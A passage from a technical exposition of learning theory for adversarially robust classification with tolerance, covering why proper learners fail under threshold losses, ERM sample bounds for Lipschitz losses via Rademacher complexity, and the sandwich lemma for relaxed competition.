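| h₀₀ | none | none | 0.100, 0.100 | 0.800, 0.800 | 0, 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.3 to 0.301 | none | 0.101, 0.100 | 0.798, 0.800 | 1, 0 |
| h₀₁ | none | 10.3 to 10.301 | 0.100, 0.101 | 0.800, 0.798 | 0, 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.4 to 0.401 | 10.4 to 10.401 | 0.101, 0.101 | 0.798, 0.798 | 1, 1 |

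All four loss patterns occur, so the threshold losses shatter the two centres. The labels, however, do not shatter any pair of points on the line:

- If one of the points lies outside every shared region and sliver, all four classifiers label it +1, so its label never changes.
- If one of them lies in a shared region, all four label it −1.
- If both lie in slivers of the same classifier, that classifier labels both −1 and the others label both +1, so the two labels never differ.
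- If they lie in slivers of different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1.

A single point in a sliver can receive either label, so the VC dimension of the class is exactly 1.

The construction depends on the jump in the threshold loss. Margins of 0.800 and 0.798 are almost the same, but the first has loss 0 and the second has loss 1. A loss that changed gradually with the margin would barely distinguish the four classifiers.

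Telling them apart by sampling would also be hard, since it takes about 90,000 random perturbations to reduce the standard error of an estimate of P to 0.001, the size of the gap. But this difficulty is not why learning fails, because the theorem applies even to a learner that knows μ and can calculate every failure fraction exactly.

If ρ is below 0.1, all four classifiers have loss 1 at both centres, and if ρ is 0.101 or more, all four have loss 0. Their loss patterns differ, and the classifiers are hard to separate, only in the narrow range between these values. All four also have worst-case loss 1 at both centres, so there is nothing to learn under the worst-case loss when the data consist only of these centres. On such data, tolerating a few failures makes the learning problem harder if ρ is in that narrow range.

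### From two centres to an unlearnable class

With k centres, the same construction uses 2^k classifiers, one for each string of k bits, and 2^(k−1) slivers around each centre. Together, the slivers around a centre must fit into the probability 1 − ρ that the shared region leaves free. For ten centres and ρ = 0.1, each centre has 512 slivers, each with probability below 0.0018. Since slivers can be as thin as necessary, k can be any number. The argument about pairs of points still applies, so the VC dimension of the class stays at 1, while the VC dimension of the losses is at least k.

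If the losses had finite VC dimension, uniform convergence would hold and ERM would succeed. Their VC dimension is unbounded, so this guarantee is lost, but some proper learner could still succeed. On the centres above, a learner could always output the classifier with no slivers, which has loss 0 everywhere. Raman and colleagues therefore remove the classifiers whose loss is too low, following an argument of Montasser and colleagues.

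For a sample of n examples, the construction uses 3n centres and keeps only the classifiers whose strings have exactly n ones. Each remaining classifier has loss 1 at n centres and loss 0 at the other 2n. The data distribution is uniform over 2n of the centres, all with label +1, and the learner does not know which 2n. For any choice of 2n centres, one of the remaining classifiers has loss 0 on all of them.

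With n = 1, there are three centres and three classifiers, each of which fails at a different centre. The data come from two of the centres, and the learner sees one example from one of them. It should choose a classifier that fails at one of the other two centres, but it can't tell which of those two belongs to the distribution. Its risk is 0 if it guesses right and 1/2 if it guesses wrong, which gives 1/4 when averaged over the possible distributions.

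The same reasoning works for every n. The learner has seen at most n of the 2n centres in the distribution, and has to output a classifier that fails at n of the 3n centres. Any centre it has not seen belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2. So on average, at least n/2 of the failures fall on the distribution's 2n centres, which gives a risk of at least 1/4. This average is over both distributions and samples, so for at least one distribution the average risk over random samples is at least 1/4.

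Since the average risk is at least 1/4, the risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Let p be the probability that the risk is above 1/8. No risk exceeds 1, so the average is at most p + (1 − p)/8, and this bound reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

So far, each sample size has its own class, and each class is finite, so a proper learner could learn any one of them from a large enough sample. To obtain a single class that no proper learner can learn, however large the sample, Raman and colleagues combine the classes for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each its own group of centres, far from the other groups.

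When the groups are combined, a classifier built for one group must not do well on the centres of another, or the learner could output it and avoid the difficulty. Each classifier therefore also errs on the shared region around every centre of every other group, together with a small extra patch that takes P above ρ. It then has loss 1 at all those centres, so choosing it would only increase the risk. Raman and colleagues check case by case that, even with these additions, no pair of points receives all four labellings, so the VC dimension remains at most 1. For any proper learner and any n, the group with 3n centres gives a distribution on which n examples are too few.

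### Finitely many perturbations

The construction needs ever thinner slivers, so it must eventually stop if the number of perturbations is finite. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses an earlier result that, with K perturbations, the VC dimension of the worst-case losses is at most of order VC·ln K, where VC is the VC dimension of the class. A counting argument gives a limit of the same order for the threshold loss. ERM, which is a proper learner, therefore needs at most on the order of VC·ln K examples for a fixed accuracy and confidence.

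A set of n inputs has at most nK perturbed versions, and the labels of those versions determine the threshold loss at every input, whatever μ is. A class of VC dimension 1 can label nK points in at most nK + 1 ways. Shattering n inputs requires 2^n loss patterns, so 2^n can be at most nK + 1. With K = 1,000, n can be at most 13. For a class of larger VC dimension, the same count gives a limit on n of order VC·ln K.

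The bit-string construction comes close to the logarithmic limit, so the logarithm is not just an artefact of the counting. Suppose the 1,000 perturbations are equally likely and ρ = 0.1. The shared region around each centre contains 100 of them, leaving 900 for slivers of one perturbation each. With ten centres, each needs 512 slivers, so the construction can shatter ten inputs, compared with the limit of 13.

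Digital images have finitely many perturbations, so strictly speaking the impossibility theorem does not apply to them. But the finite bound is of little practical use, because ln K is again about 8,700 for a small colour picture. Even for a class of VC dimension 10, VC·ln K is 87,000, more than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, and neural networks have far larger VC dimensions.

The hard classes can also be built on digital images. With this many perturbations and ρ = 0.1, slivers fit around more than 12,000 centres. By the argument above, there is therefore a class of VC dimension 1 for which every proper learner with only 4,000 examples has, on some distribution, a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For threshold classifiers under the 0-1 loss, 22 examples are enough to keep the risk at or below 1/8 with probability 6/7. A tolerance of 10% does nothing to close this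 gap in the worst case, although the classes that produce it do not resemble the networks that engineers train.

### Learners that may leave the class

An improper learner can easily succeed on the hard classes by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers built for the same group of centres. Each sliver belongs to at most one of the three, so when that classifier errs on it, the other two outvote it. The vote is wrong only on the shared regions, so its failure fraction is exactly ρ and its loss is 0 at every centre in the group, which no classifier that remained in the class achieves.

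Improper learners succeed in general under a related relaxation. Ashtiani and colleagues require the learner to resist every perturbation in a ball of radius r, but compare it with the best classifier in the class for a slightly larger ball. This gives the learner slack in the size of the perturbations rather than in the share of failures. Proper learners still fail under this relaxation for some classes of VC dimension 1 with Euclidean balls.

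But an improper learner needs only one extra step. In the realizable setting, it runs robust ERM with the larger ball and then replaces the resulting classifier's prediction at each point with the majority prediction in a small ball around that point. The number of examples it needs grows linearly with the VC dimension, though it also depends on the dimension of the input space. Ashtiani and colleagues call the result "almost proper" because it is a smoothed version of a classifier in the class.

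It appears to be an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner for the threshold loss. In 2022, Raman and colleagues listed this question as a direction for future work. Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 bounds are for the worst-case loss, and their proof does not carry over directly to the threshold loss.

In the realizable setting, every run of robust ERM in the vote that includes a given training example returns a classifier that is right on all of that example's perturbations. If the vote trained without the example is wrong on one of these perturbations, the errors must come from runs that left the example out. The proof bounds the number of such errors. This step fails with a positive tolerance, because a run that includes the example may still return a classifier that is wrong on a fraction ρ of the example's perturbations, including the one on which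 the vote is wrong.

A majority vote can also exceed the tolerance when every voter is within it. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and an input has three separate regions of perturbations, each with probability 0.05. Three classifiers each err on a different pair of these regions, so each has a failure fraction of 0.1 and a threshold loss of 0. But two of the three are wrong in every region, so their vote has a failure fraction of 0.15 and a loss of 1. If every voter has a failure fraction of at most ρ at an input, the vote's failure fraction there is at most 2ρ, because the vote is wrong only where at least half of the voters are.

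## Which losses on the margin can be learned by ERM?

Proper learners fail with the threshold loss because it jumps at the threshold. Raman and colleagues prove that if a loss changes at a limited rate with the margin, ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set G and distribution μ. Their sample-size bound grows quickly as the loss gets steeper, but much of that growth comes from the method of proof.

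### Lipschitz losses

A loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz in the margin if

|ℓ(m) − ℓ(m′)| ≤ L·|m − m′| for all margins m and m′.

In other words, no line between two points on its graph is steeper than L. Since margins lie between −1 and 1, only the slope on that interval matters.

| Loss | Smallest L |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 |
| Exponential | 2.72 |
| Squared | 4 |
| Capped linear, ρ = 0.1 | 5 |
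| Capped linear, ρ = 0.01 | 50 |
| Tilted, t = 10 | 1,101 |
| L² norm | none |
| Threshold | none |

The last two losses have no finite L. The threshold loss is discontinuous, and the L² norm, √((1 − m)/2), is continuous but has unbounded slope as m approaches 1.

### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension applies to functions with two values, whereas most losses on the margin take many values. Raman and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of a class by its ability to fit random signs. Take n inputs and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions f on these inputs is

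E[ sup over f of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where E is the average over the coin tosses. The function f may depend on how the coins fall, so a rich class can match most of the signs. A single classifier has complexity 0, because its agreement with random signs averages out. A class that shatters the n inputs can match every sign, so its complexity is 1.

The complexity of thresholds on two inputs falls in between. A threshold gives +1 to the numbers below its cut-off, so it can match the signs (+, +), (+, −) and (−, −) exactly, which gives a value of 1 for each. For (−, +), it can match only one sign, which gives 0. The complexity is the average over the four cases, 3/4.

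On many inputs, a class of finite VC dimension d can match only slightly more than half of the signs. It produces at most (en/d)^d patterns of labels on n inputs, as Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017) recall in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, and a standard result called Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of N such patterns by √(2·ln N/n). Together they give

√(2d·ln(en/d)/n),

which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For thresholds on 1,000 inputs, there are 1,001 patterns and the complexity is at most 0.12.

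Low Rademacher complexity implies uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class at once, the average loss on the sample differs from the true risk by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). This last term is also proportional to the largest possible loss, which is a small constant for the losses considered here. The remaining step is to bound the complexity of the losses.

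### The proof

The proof removes the loss function, moves the average over perturbations outside the supremum, and then applies the bound above to each perturbation separately.

To remove the loss, Raman and colleagues use the contraction principle of Ledoux and Talagrand. Applying an L-Lipschitz function to every member of a class multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most L. To see why, fix every sign except σ₁ and write A(h) for the contribution of the other examples. Averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives half the largest value, over pairs of classifiers h and h′, of

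A(h) + A(h′) + ℓ(m₁) − ℓ(m₁′),

where m₁ and m₁′ are the two classifiers' margins at the first example. The difference between the two losses is at most L·|m₁ − m₁′|. Since h and h′ can swap roles, dropping the absolute value does not change the largest value. Replacing ℓ(m₁) by L·m₁ therefore never lowers the average. Doing the same for each example in turn leaves L times the complexity of the margins.

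The margin at example i is yᵢ·E[h(g(xᵢ))], with g drawn from μ. Multiplying a random sign by yᵢ gives another random sign, so the labels drop out. The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema:

sup over h of E_g[(1/n)·Σ σᵢ h(g(xᵢ))] ≤ E_g[sup over h of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ h(g(xᵢ))].

The left side uses one classifier, which has to do well on average over all perturbations. The right side can use a different classifier for each perturbation, so it is at least as large. Suppose two perturbations are equally likely, and one classifier scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while another does the reverse. Then the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

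For each fixed g, the right side involves only the usual problem of fitting random signs at the points g(x₁), …, g(xₙ). The bound √(2d·ln(en/d)/n) holds for any n points, so it holds for every g and for the average over g. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most L times this bound.

Anderson and Benedikt (2025), in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects*, prove a more general form of the averaging step, showing that averaging a family of classes never produces a class with higher Rademacher complexity than the family's most complex member. They trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Ben Yaacov in model theory, a branch of logic.

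Solving for n gives the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within ε of the true risk for every classifier in the class if the number of examples is of order

(VC·L²·ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

As with the 0-1 loss, uniform convergence implies that ERM comes within ε of the best risk in the class with a sample of the same order. One statement of the bound in the preprint by Raman and colleagues has ln(L/δ), a misprint that the published version corrects.

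### Where the argument fails for the other losses

The argument fails at the contraction step for the threshold loss. The four classifiers on two centres from the previous section have margins of 0.800 or 0.798 at each centre, in every combination. These margins vary too little to fit random signs well, so their Rademacher complexity is only 0.001. The capped linear loss at ρ = 0.2 has L = 2.5 and raises the complexity to 0.0025, the most that contraction allows. But the threshold loss at ρ = 0.1 turns the same margins into every pattern of zeros and ones, which raises the complexity to 0.5, the highest value possible for losses of 0 and 1.

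The averaging step fails for the worst-case loss because this loss takes a supremum over perturbations g instead of an average. The most damaging g can differ across classifiers and examples, so no single g can be fixed in advance for all of them.

Low complexity under each fixed perturbation does not limit the complexity of the worst-case losses. One example has k centres with correct label +1 and one classifier for each string of k bits. Each classifier errs only in small regions near the centres where its string has a 1. These regions all lie at the same offset from their centres, and different classifiers use different offsets. A fixed shift therefore moves centres into the error regions of at most one classifier, so the class produces at most two patterns of errors. With 100 centres, the complexity of these patterns is at most 0.05, but the worst-case losses form all 2^100 patterns and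 have complexity 0.5.

Bounds for a maximum over several classes usually depend on the number of classes. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) gives bounds that involve the sum of the dimensions of the k component classes, using a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The loss of Ahmadi and colleagues, in which an adversary chooses among k distributions of perturbations, leads to a sample size that grows with log k. Averaging over perturbations does not introduce this kind of dependence, even when there are infinitely many of them.

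### What a small tolerance costs

For the capped linear loss, L = 1/(2ρ). Reducing the tolerance from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 0.01 raises L from 5 to 50 and L² from 25 to 2,500. The leading term of the bound therefore grows about a hundredfold, or 150-fold at ε = 0.05 with the logarithm included. For a class of VC dimension 10, this is an increase from about 460,000 to 69 million, before any constant factor.

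This is only an upper bound, and Raman and colleagues do not give a matching lower bound. It is probably far too pessimistic, because the contraction argument allows for a loss that rises at rate L over the whole range of margins. The capped linear loss at ρ = 0.01 rises at that rate only while P is below 1% and is flat above that.

Ahmadi and colleagues obtain a bound of a different kind by counting patterns of labels. Their learner cannot calculate failure fractions exactly, so it draws m perturbations of each training input from each of the k distributions and minimises the loss on those draws. With m of order ln(1/ε)/ε², the number of training inputs it needs is of order

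(VC·ln(mk/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

A steeper loss requires a more accurate estimate of P, and so more draws per input. But the number of draws appears only inside a logarithm, which suggests that a steeper loss should not require many more training inputs.

A covering argument confirms this for every L-Lipschitz loss with values between 0 and 1. It starts from a lemma that Haussler proved in 1995, which Shao and Tao (2026) restate in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*. For a class of VC dimension d and any α, at most (C/α)^d classifiers, where C is a constant, are enough to cover the class, meaning that every classifier in the class disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction α of the points.

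Here the points are the perturbed training inputs, each obtained by picking a training input at random and applying a g drawn from μ. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction α of these points, their failure fractions differ by at most α on average over the training inputs. Their margins then differ by at most 2α on average, and their losses by at most 2Lα. Setting α = ε/(2L) keeps the difference in losses below ε. To within ε, the class therefore has no more loss patterns on the sample than a finite class of (2CL/ε)^d classifiers. The sample size for a finite class grows with the logarithm of its size, which here is d·ln(2CL/ε). Chaining, a standard refinement that combines covers of different fineness, removes ε from the logarithm. For L of at least 2, the number of examples needed is then of order

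(VC·ln L + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This replaces L² with ln L. It can be deduced from Haussler's lemma and standard methods, but Raman and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

The slivers from the previous section show that the remaining logarithm is necessary for proper learners. For ρ = 0.01, the example has seven pairs of centres, all with correct label +1, and 128 classifiers, one for each way of choosing one centre from every pair. Around each of its chosen centres, a classifier errs on its own sliver, which has probability exactly 0.01, and it is right everywhere else. Its capped linear loss is 1 at the chosen centres and 0 at the others. Each centre needs 64 slivers, which fit because their total probability is 0.64. The VC dimension is again 1.

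Now suppose that one centre in each pair is slightly rarer in the data than the other. The best classifier fails at the rarer centre of every pair, so a proper learner has to work out which centre that is. If the frequencies differ by a relative amount of order ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε² examples from each pair, or 7/ε² in all. For a general small ρ, about log₂(1/ρ) pairs fit, and d separate copies of the construction give a class of VC dimension d. For the hardest such classes, a proper learner therefore needs at least on the order of

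VC·ln(1/ρ)/ε²

examples, which matches the upper bound up to constant factors, apart from the term for δ.

Moving from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 0.01 therefore about doubles the number of examples that the hardest classes require, instead of multiplying it by a hundred. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that in the agnostic setting, an improper learner needs only on the order of (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for the worst-case loss itself. Under the L² bound, ERM on the capped linear loss at ρ = 0.01 might need thousands of times as many. Under the sharper bound, the increase is at most a factor of order ln(1/ρ), which is about 4.6.

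### Continuity is enough

Raman and colleagues note that the Lipschitz condition is sufficient for proper learning but not necessary. Their example is a loss that ignores the perturbations and equals the 0-1 loss on the original input. ERM learns it for every class of finite VC dimension, although it is not a Lipschitz function of the margin.

For losses that depend only on the failure fraction P, their theorem implies that continuity is enough. Any continuous function on [0, 1] can be approximated uniformly by Lipschitz functions, for example by joining closely spaced points on its graph with straight lines. If a Lipschitz loss never differs from the original by more than ε, switching between them changes any classifier's true risk and sample average by at most ε each. So if the sample average of the Lipschitz loss is within ε of its true risk for every classifier, the sample average of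 the original loss is within 3ε of its true risk. Uniform convergence therefore carries over, and ERM succeeds. This is a deduction from the theorem, not a published result.

The L^q norm, which is P^(1/q) for the 0-1 loss, shows what this costs. For q above 1, its graph is vertical at P = 0, so it is not Lipschitz. But one can replace the part between P = 0 and P = ε^q with a straight line. The norm rises only from 0 to ε on this stretch, so the change is at most ε. The line has slope ε/ε^q = ε^(1 − q) in P, and the rest of the graph is less steep. The slope in m is half as large, so L = ε^(1 − q)/2. Putting this into the bound of Raman and colleagues gives a sample size of order

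VC/ε^(2q),

up to logarithms. At q = 2 and ε = 0.1, the straight line covers failure fractions up to 1%, and 1/ε^(2q) is 10,000. At q = 10 it is 10²⁰. The bound grows without limit as q rises and the norm approaches the worst-case loss.

The covering argument again gives a much smaller sample size. Since ln L is roughly (q − 1)·ln(1/ε), the sample size is of order q·VC/ε², up to a factor of ln(1/ε). For q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is about 2,300 times the VC dimension, before constants. Proper learners cannot avoid the linear growth in q on the hardest classes, because a sliver of probability 2^(−q) is enough to give a norm of 1/2, and about q pairs of centres have room for slivers of that size. The number of examples therefore still grows without limit as q increases, as expected from the impossibility theorem for the worst-case loss, but far more slowly than the first bound suggests.

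Continuity may also be close to necessary. The construction on which proper learners fail under the threshold loss needs a jump in the loss, but the jump's location and size matter little. The construction therefore appears to adapt to any loss on P with a jump, although Raman and colleagues prove the result only for the threshold loss.

### Learning with infinite VC dimension

A class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable under the 0-1 loss, but Raman and colleagues show that it can be learnable under every Lipschitz loss on the margin if the perturbations are suitable. Their example is the class of sine-wave classifiers

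h(x) = sign(sin(ωx)),

with one classifier for each real number ω and the convention that sign(0) = +1. The perturbations multiply the input by a random factor c, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

Since sin(−z) = −sin(z), the classifier's outputs at cx and −cx are opposite, except at isolated points where the sine is zero. The factors c and −c are equally likely, so the average output is 0 for every nonzero x and ω. If x = 0 or ω = 0, the output is +1 for every perturbation.

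The infinitely many classifiers therefore have only two average outputs. One is +1 everywhere, and the other is +1 at zero and 0 everywhere else. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound for finite classes shows that 877 examples are enough to estimate every classifier's risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however steep the loss is. Raman and colleagues give a sample size of order (L² + ln(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the VC dimension but keeps the factor L² from contraction.

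ERM learns almost nothing here. Every classifier with a nonzero ω fails on half of the perturbations of every nonzero input, whatever its label, which amounts to guessing. For data without zeros, the learner only has to decide whether always answering +1 is better than guessing. Under the average loss, it is better when more than half of the labels are +1. Under the capped linear loss with ρ of at most 1/2, guessing has the maximum loss of 1 on every input, so always answering +1 is never worse. The class is learnable because the perturbations remove nearly all the information that could distinguish its members.

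Averaging over perturbations can also remove complexity without making the classifiers useless. The classifiers on a line that differ from a threshold at only finitely many points form a class with infinite VC dimension, because they can label any finite set of inputs in every way. But if the perturbations are shifts drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, a finite set of points has probability zero, so each classifier has the same margins as the threshold it came from. ERM then needs no more examples than it does for thresholds, and the margins can take any value between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss still counts errors at the finitely many changed points in full.

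Raman and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. Averaging handles perturbations of any complexity when the class has finite VC dimension, and well-chosen perturbations can still smooth out the complexity of a class with infinite VC dimension. They compare this with vicinal risk minimisation (Chapelle and colleagues, 2000), which trains a classifier on a distribution around each example instead of on the example alone.

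## What can be guaranteed against a stricter standard?

Proper learning also becomes possible if the learner faces an easier target. In the results above, the same loss measures both the learner and the best classifier in the class. Raman and colleagues study a second kind of relaxation, relaxed competition, which uses two losses between 0 and 1. The first, ℓ₁, measures the learner. The second, ℓ₂, sets the target and is at least as large as ℓ₁ for every classifier and every input. A learner that outputs the classifier ĥ succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

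R₁(ĥ) ≤ inf over h of R₂(h) + ε,

where R₁ and R₂ are the average losses over the data distribution D and the infimum (inf) is the lowest value in the class. Such a guarantee is valuable when some classifier in the class does well even under the harsher loss. If none does, the target is close to 1 and almost any output meets it.

### The sandwich lemma

Raman and colleagues prove that ERM on the stricter loss ℓ₂ succeeds whenever some third loss between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ has uniform convergence, a result they call sandwich uniform convergence.

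For the proof, let R_mid be the true risk under the middle loss, and let S_mid and S₂ be the sample averages of the middle and harsher losses. ERM outputs the classifier ĥ with the lowest S₂, and h* is the classifier with the lowest true risk R₂. Five inequalities lead from one to the other:

1. R₁(ĥ) ≤ R_mid(ĥ), because ℓ₁ is never above the middle loss.
2. R_mid(ĥ) ≤ S_mid(ĥ) + ε/2, by uniform convergence of the middle loss.
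3. S_mid(ĥ) ≤ S₂(ĥ), because the middle loss is never above ℓ₂.
4. S₂(ĥ) ≤ S₂(h*), because ERM chose ĥ.
5. S₂(h*) ≤ R₂(h*) + ε/2, because h* does not depend on the sample.

Together, the steps give R₁(ĥ) ≤ R₂(h*) + ε. The fifth step concerns a single fixed classifier, so it needs few examples. With ε at 5%, 2,952 are enough for it to hold with probability 97.5%. Only the second step needs uniform convergence, because it concerns ĥ, which depends on the sample. The bound holds even if the harsher loss lacks uniform convergence and S₂(ĥ) is far below R₂(ĥ), because the guarantee does not cover R₂(ĥ).

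The middle loss appears only in the proof. The learner never computes it and need not know what it is.

### Two tolerances

In the first application, ℓ₁ is the threshold loss at tolerance ρ and ℓ₂ is the threshold loss at a lower tolerance ρ*. The middle loss is a ramp that stays at 0 until the failure fraction P reaches ρ*, then rises in a straight line to 1 at ρ:

min(1, max(0, (P − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*))).

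With ρ = 0.05 and ρ* = 0.01, a classifier that fails on 3% of perturbations has a ramp loss of 0.5. Its threshold loss is 0 at tolerance 0.05 and 1 at tolerance 0.01. Setting ρ* = 0 turns the ramp loss into the capped linear loss.

The ramp is a Lipschitz function of the margin with L = 1/(2(ρ − ρ*)), so it has uniform convergence for every class of finite VC dimension. By the sandwich lemma, ERM at tolerance ρ* returns a classifier whose risk at tolerance ρ is within ε of the best risk at ρ*. The number of examples it needs is of order

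(VC·ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε))/(ρ − ρ*)² + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For ρ = 0.05, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² rises sixteenfold, from 625 to 10,000, as ρ* goes from 0.01 to 0.04. The covering argument for Lipschitz losses replaces this factor with a logarithm, so the same change in ρ* raises the leading term by about half.

If the learner knows μ, it can also minimise the ramp directly. By uniform convergence, its ramp risk is then within ε of the best ramp risk in the class, and that best ramp risk is at most the best risk at ρ*. The guarantee is therefore at least as good, and the ramp is continuous.

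This is consistent with the theorem that proper learners can fail at every tolerance. In the theorem's bit-string construction, every classifier errs on a shared region of probability ρ around each centre. At any lower tolerance ρ*, every classifier therefore has loss 1 at every centre, so the best possible risk is 1 and the guarantee only bounds the learner's risk by 1 + ε.

For a given data distribution, few tolerances can be this bad, because the best risk in the class never rises as the tolerance increases and can fall by at most 1 in total. If we divide the tolerances from 0 to 0.1 into 20 steps of 0.005, the best risk can fall by 0.1 or more on at most ten of them. On each of the other steps, ERM at the lower tolerance comes within 0.1 + ε of the best risk at the higher one. The bit-string construction is the extreme case, in which the best risk falls from 1 to 0 exactly at ρ.

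### Robust ERM protects against any μ fixed in advance

The harsher loss can also be the worst-case loss. The capped linear loss lies between the threshold loss at ρ and the worst-case loss, because P can be positive only if some perturbation causes an error. The sandwich lemma then shows that robust ERM returns a classifier with

(threshold risk at ρ) ≤ (best worst-case risk in the class) + ε.

The sample size is the one above with ρ* = 0. Robust ERM does not use μ, so the same classifier satisfies this bound whatever μ is. Only the proof uses μ, to define the middle loss.

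On the hard classes of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, the output of robust ERM can have a high worst-case risk even though some classifier in the class has risk 0. But the theorem shows that, with enough data, the output's failure fraction exceeds ρ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. On most of the inputs where an adversary could find an error, a random search would therefore rarely find one.

More data also gives a smaller ρ. Halving ρ takes about four times as many examples under the published bound, but only on the order of VC/ε² additional examples under the bound from the covering argument. With the covering argument, ρ can therefore shrink exponentially with the sample size.

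Raman and colleagues describe this guarantee as independent of the measure, meaning that for each μ fixed before the sample is drawn, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It need not hold for a μ chosen after training. In the earlier example, each classifier errs at its own offset from the centres, so once the learner has output ĥ, an adversary can concentrate μ on the offset where ĥ errs. Then P = 1 at every centre where ĥ has worst-case loss 1, so the threshold risk equals the worst-case risk at every ρ below 1.

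This problem does not arise for a finite list of distributions. Dividing δ by 100 is enough to cover 100 of them at once, and this adds about 4.6 to the term ln(1/δ).

Raman and colleagues leave perturbation distributions that depend on the input x to future work, but their framework allows some dependence because a perturbation g can be any function and so may move different inputs by different amounts. For example, one can draw u uniformly between −1 and 1 and shift x by u·s(x), where s is a function fixed in advance.

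### Slack in the radius

In tolerant learning, the two-radius relaxation described earlier, the two standards differ in the size of the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) introduced this relaxation, which evaluates the learner at radius r and the target at radius (1 + γ)r. The motivation is that nobody knows exactly which radius counts as small, so it makes little sense to require the learner to match the best classifier at one precise radius.

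Their first learner perturbs the training data and then smooths the trained classifier, as practitioners already did. It replaces each training input with a random point from the larger ball around it and trains an ordinary classifier on these points. To label a new input, it takes the classifier's majority label in a ball of radius γr around that input.

Smoothing, which predicts the majority label in a small disc around each point, turns a low failure fraction into a worst-case guarantee. In the plane with γ = 0.1, the smoothing disc has radius 0.1r. A disc of radius 1.1r around an input has 121 times its area. If the classifier errs on at most 1/363 of this larger disc, its errors fill at most a third of any smoothing disc inside it. The majority label is therefore correct at every point within r of the input.

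This argument requires many more examples in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, the permitted failure fraction is a third of (γ/(1 + γ))^d, and the number of examples grows in proportion to (1 + 1/γ)^d, which is about 26 billion for γ = 0.1 and d = 10. The method also needs some classifier with risk 0 at the larger radius. Otherwise, even a small error rate in the best classifier could exceed the failure fraction that smoothing permits.

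A second learner avoids both problems by boosting, which combines many classifiers in a vote. The vote's training error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so reaching a failure fraction of order 11^(−d) takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to d. A small subset of the training examples is enough to reconstruct the vote, which limits how much it can overfit. The learner smooths the vote as before, so its output may lie well outside the original class.

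Without tolerance, perturbing and smoothing can fail even for threshold classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with one input at −1, labelled +1, and one at 1, labelled −1, where perturbations can move each input by any distance less than 1. Only a cut-off at exactly 0 is robust, and a learner trained on randomly perturbed data will almost never choose exactly 0. If the test perturbations are at most 0.9, any cut-off between −0.1 and 0.1 is robust.

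### When tolerant learning can be proper

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues constructed a counterexample showing that slack in the radius is not enough by itself for proper learners to succeed. A classifier's errors around a centre form a sequence of isolated points that converges to the centre, so every ball around the centre, however small, contains some of them. The worst-case losses at r and (1 + γ)r are therefore identical, and the larger radius does not help the learner.

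Allowing a fraction of perturbations to fail removes this difficulty. The isolated points have probability zero under a uniform μ, so P = 0 and the threshold loss is 0 at every tolerance. Smoothing also removes these points, so the 2025 learner needs only one step outside the class. Its analysis also bounds the original classifier's loss on a finite set of perturbations from below by the smoothed classifier's loss at radius r, and from above by the original classifier's loss at the larger radius.

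A proper learner can succeed if the classifiers have no isolated errors. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022), Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues call a classifier regular if, roughly, every point lies in a ball on which the label is constant. They prove that a tolerant form of robust ERM succeeds for regular classes of finite VC dimension. The perturbation sets can have any shape of bounded diameter, and the target error allows for perturbations up to a distance γ outside them.

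Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that some slack of this kind is necessary even for linear classifiers. Their example uses all linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. Each boundary cuts a cap from a sphere of radius slightly above W, and the smallest of these caps are tiny. They divide the sphere into patches, each large enough to contain one of the smallest caps, and build each input's perturbation set from many patches. Every classifier then fails on at least a third of the inputs, and a proper learner cannot determine from its sample which third to fail on.

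Unlike earlier counterexamples, which relied on an artificial class of classifiers, this one relies on artificial perturbation sets. The tolerant guarantee applies to linear classifiers, which are regular because every point lies in a ball on its own side of the boundary.

Raman and colleagues put a similar condition on the perturbations. The learner runs robust ERM over the full set G, but its risk counts only perturbations in a smaller set G′. They call G′ r-nice if, for every input x, every classifier h in the class and every perturbation g in G′, some ball of radius r inside G contains g and h gives the same output on x under every perturbation in that ball.

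The middle loss is now the worst-case loss over a finite set of perturbations, chosen so that every such ball contains at least one of them. If some g in G′ causes an error, so does every perturbation in the ball around it, including a member of the finite set. A set of N perturbations raises the VC dimension of the losses by a factor of at most order ln N, so uniform convergence holds. The learner does not need to know G′, so the guarantee covers every r-nice subset of G.

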